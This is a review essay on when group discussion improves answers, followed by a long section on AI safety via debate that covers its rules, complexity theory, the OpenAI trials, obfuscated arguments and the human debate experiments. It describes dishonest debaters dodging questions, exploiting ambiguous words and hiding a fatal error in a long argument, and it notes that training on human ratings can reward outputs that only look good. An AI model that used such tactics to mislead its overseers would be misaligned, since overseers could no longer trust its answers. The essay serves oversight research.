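Laughlin and Ellis (1986) proposed an explanation for why the truth wins on some problems and not on others. They call a problem demonstrable if people can show that its answer is correct within a shared system of words or mathematics. This requires four things:

1. The group agrees on the system, such as arithmetic or a set of written rules.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer.
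3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see one.
4. The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The third condition explains how a group can accept an answer that most of its members could not have found. Checking that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10 takes less insight than thinking of 5 cents. When people lack the concepts needed to check an answer, this advantage disappears. In an experiment by Levin and Druyan, children discussed a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, and their answers got worse. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children's wrong arguments may have been sensible given what they knew.

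The fourth condition can fail even on simple arithmetic. Trouche and colleagues gave 151 French ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, or €10 on each sale. Many children said €10 because they counted buying the stamp back for more as a €10 loss. Children with the correct answer prevailed in only eight of 13 groups, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems.

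These children could justify their own answer but may have had trouble explaining what was wrong with the other one. Workers in Cicero's word game also had to explain why their own word was right and why a tempting one was wrong. It may also be hard to show that evidence is missing. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso had 239 Argentinian undergraduates judge short logical arguments. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better on the invalid arguments. A worker who says that a sentence does *not* show that Giuliani lived in New York has a similar task, since they must show that a plausible conclusion does not follow.

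Demonstrability can become a circular explanation if researchers decide that a problem lacked it only after a group has failed to settle on the correct answer. The stamp problem looks as demonstrable as the others from its description. The idea is most useful to a requester who can check the conditions for demonstrability before paying for discussion, for instance by testing whether trained workers recognise a good solution.

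### Correcting a wrong majority

In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) examined how discussion affects majority vote. They recruited 1,958 visitors to science festivals in 11 French towns and seated them in rooms of roughly 20 to 210 people. The visitors thought about a problem in silence for five minutes and then talked to their neighbours, writing down an answer every minute.

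On the Paul and Linda puzzle, 12% of participants were right before the discussion and 84% afterwards. On a version of the bat-and-ball puzzle, the figures were 41% and 91%. Of the 13 groups that worked on these puzzles, only two had a majority who were right before discussion, but all 13 did afterwards. More votes would not have helped with the Paul and Linda puzzle, since no group had more than 17% correct at the start.

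An earlier paper, *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017), tested whether people need to talk for the right answer to spread. People in some groups discussed a problem with their neighbours, while people in others could only show each other their answers. The right answer spread through the groups that talked, but little or not at all through the silent ones. When most people share the same wrong intuition about a puzzle, the right answer looks like a mistake to them until someone explains it.

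### Estimates: seeing a number or hearing a reason

Research on numerical estimates seems at first to contradict these results. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 Zurich students questions such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. In sessions of 12, the students gave five estimates for each question and were paid for accuracy. They could not talk to each other. Between estimates, they saw the session's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. Those who saw other estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

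The reason is partly arithmetical. With errors measured as squared distances, a group's estimates always satisfy this equation:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 100 and 170, for an average of 110. If they all move halfway towards that average, their guesses become 85, 105 and 140. The average squared error of the individual guesses falls from 2,167 to 617, but diversity falls by the same amount and the group's average is still 110. Lorenz and colleagues found that students became more confident after their estimates converged, although the group had gained little.

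Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people talk and got a very different result. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* describes their experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first estimated eight quantities alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

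The researchers analysed 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. On questions the groups had not discussed, answering a second time reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so extra time to think does not explain the gain.

Navajas and colleagues found that a single group's answer after discussion was no more accurate than the average of five independent estimates. Discussion had an advantage only when they averaged the answers of several groups. It reduced the bias that people shared but increased the differences between groups. Averaging cancels out those differences but does not remove a shared bias, no matter how many people take part.

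An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose individual estimates are 60 too low on average, with a standard deviation of 150. Groups' agreed answers are only 20 too low, with a standard deviation of 90. If all the answers are independent, the expected squared error of an average is the bias squared plus the variance divided by the number of answers. Taking square roots gives these typical errors:

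| Answers averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 5 individuals | 90 |
| 1 group of five | 92 |
| 20 individuals | 69 |
| 4 groups of five | 49 |
| 1,400 individuals | 60 |

The published p-values are far too small to take literally, because they come from 1,000 random draws from the same 280 groups. But the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, and the average estimate from four student groups was again more accurate than the average of the original crowd's 5,180 first estimates.

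The two studies differ most obviously in whether people could give reasons. Navajas and colleagues asked about the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup. A person who remembers that the tournament had 64 matches can suggest two or three goals per match, which gives a range of 128 to 192. The true number was 145. Someone who sees only the estimate "150" in a list has no reason to prefer it to 60 or 400. The laboratory groups recalled reasoning together more than averaging their estimates, which is some evidence that they did.

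The type of question probably matters too. Another of the Zurich questions was the number of assaults in Switzerland, which is hard to work out by reasoning. Mercier and Claidière got mixed results on factual questions even when groups discussed them. In all six groups, discussion improved the average estimate of the number of lifts in the Empire State Building. On the World Cup question, individuals became more accurate, but the group averages did not consistently improve.

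Seeing other people's numerical estimates can sometimes help. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how much a few people dominate the exchange.

### What to expect in annotation

Based on these results, discussion should improve labels when workers can settle a dispute by pointing to a rule, a definition or something in the material. LivedIn's written guidelines meet this condition fairly well, but workers still have to judge whether a sentence makes a conclusion certain or only likely. This may be why the gains were smaller than on logic puzzles. Discussion should also help with unclear photographs and recordings, as it did for Ho and Yin.

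Workers judging whether a comment is sarcastic, or how offensive it is, may have no shared standard to appeal to, so discussion will probably do little to improve accuracy even when it produces agreement.

Many tasks fall between these cases, and a small pilot on questions with known answers can show where a new task belongs. The requester can count how many workers switch from wrong to right after a discussion and how many switch from right to wrong. On puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, the printed arguments produced 18 switches to the right answer and none away from it. If the two counts were as close as in the early MicroTalk pilot, that would be a reason not to pay for discussion.

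## The proposal to oversee AI through debate

In the experiments described so far, people argued with others who knew about as much as they did, and anyone could drop an answer that no longer seemed right. But someone checking the work of an advanced AI system may know far less than the system does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that an equally capable system argue against it, with a person judging the debate.

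One common way to train an AI system is to have people rate its outputs, so that it learns to produce whatever they rate highly. This works for tasks that people can judge even if they can't perform them, such as making a robot do a backflip. It goes wrong when an output has a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, because the system then learns to produce work that only looks good. A rival system could be rewarded for pointing out such flaws. The rival's criticisms might also be wrong, so the original system needs a chance to answer them, and the exchange becomes a debate.

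### The rules of the game

The basic version has four steps:

1. Two AI debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

Debate is a zero-sum game, which a system would learn by playing against a copy of itself many times, as programs have done with Go. This also keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Human judges are slow and expensive, so another model would learn to predict their verdicts and decide most of the training debates. After training, the system could answer questions without a debate.

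Under these rules, neither debater has to defend a wrong answer, and both may give the same answer. The hope is that they learn to open with the truth, because a false answer gives the opponent something to attack. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign one debater a wrong answer to test whether the honest debater wins.

### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable point

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. There are eight primes up to 20. Suppose that a debater called Alice claims there are nine, and that the judge has the patience to test only one number. Her opponent, Bob, can still expose the error:

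1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are five primes from 1 to 10 and four from 11 to 20.
2. Bob knows that the second figure is right, so he disputes the five.
3. Alice divides the five into three primes from 1 to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob disputes the two.
4. Alice divides the two into one prime from 6 to 7 and one from 8 to 10. Bob disputes the claim about 8 to 10.
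5. Alice has to name the prime and says 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

The judge has checked three small additions and one number. Each round roughly halves the range, so a debate about the first million numbers would take about 20 rounds. If Alice had given the correct total and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute.

Ordinary questions are harder to divide. In another example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The debaters don't mention beaches or prices, because each is supposed to pick the strongest available point. The judge therefore sees one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that path is good evidence only if both debaters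 choose well.

### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, provides a way to measure how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

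| What the judge sees | When the answer is yes | Problems this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One statement from Alice | ∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
| A statement and a reply | ∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H* accepts | PSPACE |

NP contains problems whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. For instance, checking a number's factors by multiplying them is easier than finding them. In the third row, Alice wins if she can make a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

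In theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle much harder questions by watching two perfect debaters. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should concentrate on learning, since a proof that good debates exist doesn't show how to train a system to take part in them.

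A theorem shows that a quick verifier can check PSPACE problems with the help of one untrusted adviser. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that adding an opponent still helps because the single-adviser theorem fails if the calculation includes questions to an outside source, such as a person's opinion, while the result for debate still holds. The paper looks for a single-adviser method that avoids this weakness, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) pursues one that doesn't assume any of the AI systems is truthful.

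### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

For debate to work outside mathematics, lying has to be harder than refuting a lie. It clearly is in the example with primes, because whenever Alice divides a false total, at least one part is false, and Bob can find it just by counting.

Irving and colleagues see several ways the claim could fail when the judge is human. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. A true answer may depend on concepts the judge doesn't have, or on weighing many pieces of evidence that no single line of argument covers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises similar doubts about whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to check and whether people can judge debaters who are very good at persuasion.

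Judges also have to follow an unfamiliar rule. In competitive debating, a speaker loses credit for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. Here, Alice should win if she exposes a flaw in any one of Bob's arguments, because otherwise a short debate couldn't stand in for the whole tree. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker, misleading one, and Alice refutes only the weaker one, the judge has to rule against Bob, even though the first point may still be moving. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only when the debater presenting it has overstated it.

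### The experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels.

One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal, and could not falsify them. The judge then decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. In a variant, the lying debater didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

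| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's wins, lie named in advance | Honest debater's wins, lie not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Naming the false digit made a large difference because the honest debater could choose pixels that counted against it. Workers in Cicero's word game had the same advantage over people writing one-shot arguments.

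Whether a lie succeeded depended heavily on what evidence the rules allowed. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

Instead of training the debaters, the researchers used a search program that chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the actual judge. The experiment therefore approximates perfect play but doesn't show that a system would learn it. It also compares debate only with random pixels. An honest adviser working alone might have done just as well, and an opponent is valuable mainly when the adviser might be lying. Later tests with human and model judges compared debate with a single adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with two debaters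 than with a lone adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

### Putting people in the debaters' roles

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that people play the debaters until AI systems could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Much of the uncertainty about debate concerned the human judge, and researchers could study that without machine learning. Irving and Askell argued that people would stay the same as AI methods changed.

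Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's abilities and biases. A judge who can follow a good argument may reach conclusions they would never have found alone, while a biased judge may reward debaters for appealing to that bias. There may therefore be a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it makes things worse, though Irving and Askell describe this as an intuition. Experiments could show which people are above the threshold and whether training helps.

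A useful test of debate with human debaters needs a question with a known answer and a plausible wrong one. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts, and the full argument must be too long to fit in the debate. The test must also avoid signs of lying that an AI wouldn't show. In an informal game, two people described a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who couldn't see it, and each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won. But a judge could have spoiled the test by giving each player 15 seconds to list details, because people are slow to invent them. People may also lie badly because they lack practice or don't want to lie, which would make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is.

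Irving and Askell also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell then let the judge ask questions during a debate about how fast quantum computers can solve a type of logic problem. Everyone who judged that debate picked the honest expert. These trials were informal, but they suggest that judges, like Cicero's workers, may need to be able to reply to the arguments they hear.

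### Cicero and AI debate, role by role

Irving and Askell link AI debate to crowd work. They describe Cicero as similar to a debate with human debaters and a human judge, except that in Cicero the same people debate and judge. The Cicero paper does not cite or mention AI debate.

| | Cicero | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a belief? | Both workers, who start out believing the answers they defend | The judge may; the rules don't require debaters to believe their answers |
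| Who is assigned an answer? | Nobody | Nobody in the 2018 proposal; usually at least one debater in experiments |
| Who decides? | Each worker decides for themselves, and the requester then combines their answers | A separate judge |
| What earns a reward? | Taking part and, in the word game, finishing with the right answer | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Who knows more? | Neither worker by design | The debaters |
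| How do pairs form? | The system matches workers whose current answers conflict and re-matches them as answers change | A system usually plays against a copy of itself |

A Cicero worker who switches to the right answer does what the requester wants, but a debater in the AI proposal loses by switching answers. For example, Alice loses if she responds to Bob's case for Bali by changing her answer from Alaska to Hawaii.

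The results from Chen and colleagues are encouraging about judges' ability to recognise better arguments. Their workers often did so even after committing to a wrong answer, which is arguably harder than judging from a neutral position. However, the workers had passed a test on the rules, so they knew more about the subject than many judges of AI debates would.

The results are much weaker evidence about debaters who lie. A mistaken worker offers whatever reasoning misled them, while a debater rewarded for winning would search for the most convincing case for a wrong answer and never concede. Sincerity may matter for machines too, judging by the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). If so, experiments that assign sides may overstate or understate how hard it is for a system to defend a wrong answer it believes.

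### The trials at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI ran a harder test of the idea in the second half of 2019, with paid contractors among the debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report using short, confusing physics problems that need little mathematics. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer against an opponent defending a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

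The first debates were unstructured exchanges of short messages, judged by Mechanical Turk workers, many of whom rushed. The team switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the discussion away from their weak points.

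The team therefore added a structure in which each debater had to support their position with two to four brief claims, and the opponent could object to any of them. The debate then moved to a single disputed objection, and the process repeated. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute, so a dishonest debater could no longer avoid an objection by changing the subject.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words. In the ice problem, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the water rise, because the bubble no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the bubble together, it doesn't displace more water. Each step of the argument is true under one of these meanings, so when a step was challenged,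 the debater could choose the meaning that made it true.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which step the debater would attack. For example, Bob could ask whether "displacement" includes the bubble. Alice's copy has to choose, and Bob then attacks the step that fails under the chosen meaning. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy, but human debaters had to simulate this by going back and replaying part of the debate. In the formal model, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

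Early on, the team stopped making statistical comparisons so it could find and fix failures faster. Its trials are therefore good evidence about how debates go wrong, but they don't measure how often judges reach the right answer under a finished set of rules.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even with the new rules, the team found a dishonest strategy they couldn't defeat. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find, although both know the conclusion is false.

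For example, a debate might be about whether the product of two huge primes has any factors other than 1 and itself. A quick test can show that it does without finding them. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none, and divides her claim into "no factors below *X*" and "no factors above *X*". Bob knows that one part must be false, but to tell which, he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The debaters in the 2018 theorem had unlimited computing power, so they would have factored the number.

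Alice can do something similar with any false claim *F*. She picks a statement *A* that both debaters consider about 50% likely, and asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, because *F* is false. So exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Alice can divide each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds, the argument contains 1,024 claims and only one of them is false, so a judge who checks a claim at random will almost certainly find it correct.

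Bob can protest that there must be an error somewhere. But Alice could say the same about a long, sound argument of his, and the judge would have trouble telling the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to fool anyone, since a judge might understand that factoring is hard. They were more worried about the physics debates because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

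They had no solution, and concluded that judges may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. One later approach, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An opponent can then find a bad step with a reasonable amount of computation. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, people have to judge the same number of steps however long the argument is. But writing everything out gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, in which debaters explored only a small part of a vast argument.

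### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes the critic's job. Alice, the prover, divides her answer into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than identify a false one. Alice then picks one for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains or loses points in proportion to his error, depending on whether she is right about the direction. The process repeats until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly.

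Suppose Alice's argument depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but says they can't all be true. To simplify, suppose a person immediately checks the subclaim that Alice picks. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is also zero if she bets that 90% is too high. She has also lost the initial reward for giving an answer that Bob considers likely, so she has no incentive to obfuscate.

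If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 points whichever one she picks. Bob therefore loses only a little by raising unfounded doubts. He can reject a correct argument that needs all ten subclaims by casting a little doubt on each. Rewards grow in later rounds to make up for this, but the method still works only for arguments that small doubts can't overturn.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number ρ. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion must be off by at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because an error of 0.1 in each can completely overturn the conclusion. If eight of twelve studies find a drug effective, overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. When the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has only a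 one-in-four chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. The method is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of independent evidence than to those that rest on long chains of reasoning. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs instead.

The guarantee also requires that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she uses, that people judge the final claims correctly, and that training leads both debaters to nearly optimal strategies. If Alice knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, the method rejects her answer. Rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it means that debate can't confirm some things that both systems know. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers have since corrected the definition.

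The computation could also be very large. In the proof, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2 raised to three times the number of subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. A trained model might estimate probabilities with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also concerns average rewards, so a judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

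The first attempts to train language models this way have gone badly. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens when both sides play almost perfectly, but it shows that rewarding models for winning may not be enough to make them play that way.

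## Human debaters and judges who have not read the text

Researchers at New York University measured how often judges of a debate reach the right answer, which the team at OpenAI had not done. They published three experiments in 2022 and 2023 in which people argued about long stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judges had only minutes to look at it or could not see it at all. In the first two experiments, reading arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the third, judges were more accurate with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser.

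This set-up is called information asymmetry because the debaters can use evidence that the judge cannot see or has no time to study. Researchers can cheaply turn ordinary people into experts and non-experts by having only some of them read an obscure science-fiction story, since general knowledge rarely helps the judge guess what happened in it. The researchers know the right answers, so they can also score the judges.

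### Questions that take a careful reading

All three experiments used questions from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test how well computer programs understand long texts. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and most are science-fiction stories. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about it.

The researchers then gave every question to two groups of people. Five people had 45 seconds to skim or search the text and answer, while three to five others could read all of it at their own pace. A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong but the careful readers agreed on an answer. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard by this definition. When three new people read the texts carefully, their majority answer was right on 89% of the hard questions.

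These questions are hard because the judge has not read the story, whereas workers read the LivedIn sentences in full and still got the answer wrong. Majority vote works well here if the voters read the story, so a requester who only wanted correct labels would pay for the reading and skip the debate. The experiments are useful because they imitate a case in which the judge cannot read the text and has to learn from people who have.

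For the debates, the researchers kept two of the four options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

### One argument for each side

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest experiment. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. Each writer read a story and argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters, using one to three short quotes from the text as support. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were correct. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus when a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge picked a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

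The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds to look at the story and any material provided with it, and earned 40 cents for each correct answer. Each judge worked under several of the conditions in this table but never saw the same question twice.

| What the judge could see for 90 seconds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 68.0% |
| The story and both writers' quotes | 73.3% |
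| The story, the quotes and both arguments | 71.7% |

These figures cover about half of the questions, those with a wrong answer that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Quotes helped judges, but the arguments written around them did not. The opposing writers were still useful because each picked out the evidence for one side, which judges could apparently use just as well without an explanation.

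Lack of time is not an obvious explanation. Judges who saw arguments took a median of 57 seconds, well under the limit, and pilots with limits between 60 and 120 seconds gave similar results. Distrust may have played a part. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after being misled. But these judges were no less accurate than those who used the arguments.

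Showing workers an argument for each side had not helped them in an early MicroTalk pilot either. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments in their own study failed because the two writers had worked separately. Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so neither could point out its flaws.

### Adding counter-arguments

The team tested this explanation in a follow-up. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to attack the existing arguments, again with quotes from the story. One question shows what the judges had to work with. It asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans:

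- **Correct answer:** to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master.
- **Wrong answer:** to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters who are hunting them.

Both debaters quote the ship telling its passengers that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The debater arguing for the wrong answer claims that the masters are probably bounty hunters, who typically want their captives unharmed. The debater arguing for the correct answer says that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

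Each side then attacks the other's argument once. The writer defending the wrong answer calls the opposing argument deceptive because it leaves out the masters' ill intent and quotes a comparison of the passengers to "rabbits in a snare". The writer defending the correct answer repeats that the story contains no bounty hunters and quotes the ship's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

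The last quote should settle the question, since it gives the masters a motive unrelated to a bounty. The argument against the correct answer never addresses the absence of bounty hunters, but the exchange ends there, so nobody can demand a line that mentions them. A judge with the whole story can search it for the word "bounty" and settle the question without reading either side's reasoning.

The judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of 32 who had taken part in a pilot. They had up to five minutes with the story to give a first answer and up to five more to give a second. The same judges worked in two conditions. In one, they saw quotes and arguments before the first answer and counter-arguments before the second. In the other, they saw only the story and quotes both times. Judges could decline to answer. The researchers tried two payment schemes, one that made answering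 worthwhile for judges who were at least 60% sure and one that set this threshold at 75%. The table gives the second answers.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer if 60% sure** | | | |
| Without arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| With arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| **Answer if 75% sure** | | | |
| Without arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| With arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

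When judges chose to answer, they were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them under the looser scheme, and 83% in both cases under the stricter scheme. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Under the looser scheme, reading the counter-arguments barely changed judges' accuracy, which was 72.8% before and 72.2% afterwards.

Poor writing was not obviously the problem. When the researchers graded a sample, all four kinds of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. The choice of questions may have mattered more, because an argument can't help a judge much if the case for the wrong answer is nearly as good. Some questions were about things like a story's mood, and the graders thought both answers to these were defensible.

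The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since the published statistics for judges' confidence imply that the analysis included only 13 people. Still, the condition without arguments was hard to beat, because judges had up to ten minutes with the story, enough to read perhaps half of it, and spent none of that time on a misleading argument.

### Experienced debaters and a judge who asks questions

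In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story at all, and they replaced the hired writers with people who knew how to argue. Of their 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and most of the others were members of the research team. Everyone took turns as debater and judge, but nobody judged two questions about the same story. The researchers kept only hard questions that all the careful readers had agreed on and that could not be answered from a sentence or two.

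A debate runs as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and estimates the probability that each is correct.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge updates the probabilities and can ask questions, request quotes or say what still needs proof.
4. The debaters reply in turn, and the judge either ends the debate or asks for another round.

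Each speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotes. A round can therefore reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The software highlights genuine quotes, so the judge knows that debaters haven't invented them.

Judges tried to maximise their average score on a leaderboard. If *p* is the final probability that the judge gives the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds requested, the score is:

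score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who ends at 90% for the correct answer after two extra rounds scores −0.25. Stopping immediately at 50% scores −1, and giving 99% to the wrong answer scores below −6. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real beliefs and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The small deduction for each round discourages them from continuing to ask for quotes until they have seen most of the story.

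### Consultancy as the comparison

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being correct. The judge can ask questions and knows which answer the consultant is defending, but not whether it is correct. The consultant can write twice as much per round as each debater, so both procedures allow the same total amount of text and quotation.

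Training AI systems on human ratings can teach them to produce answers that only look good, and consultancy imitates this weakness. Michael and colleagues call consultancy a worst-case version because the adviser deliberately misleads the judge half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that consultancy also resembles the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

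The researchers published debates and consultancies on the same question to show how the two differ. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells weapons to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov as saying, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer, but asked for the whole passage about the sale. The honest debater then found a line in which Pashkov drops an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The dishonest debater finally supplied the passage, which included Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket. The judge ended at 99% confidence in the correct answer.

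In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line about disturbances. No opponent was there to bring up the invoice, and the judge did not reach the correct answer.

### Accuracy, length and confidence

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, debate's true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The researchers didn't randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy. They devised consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and some participants had changed by then. The difference remained just significant when they adjusted for who was judging (p = 0.049).

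| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

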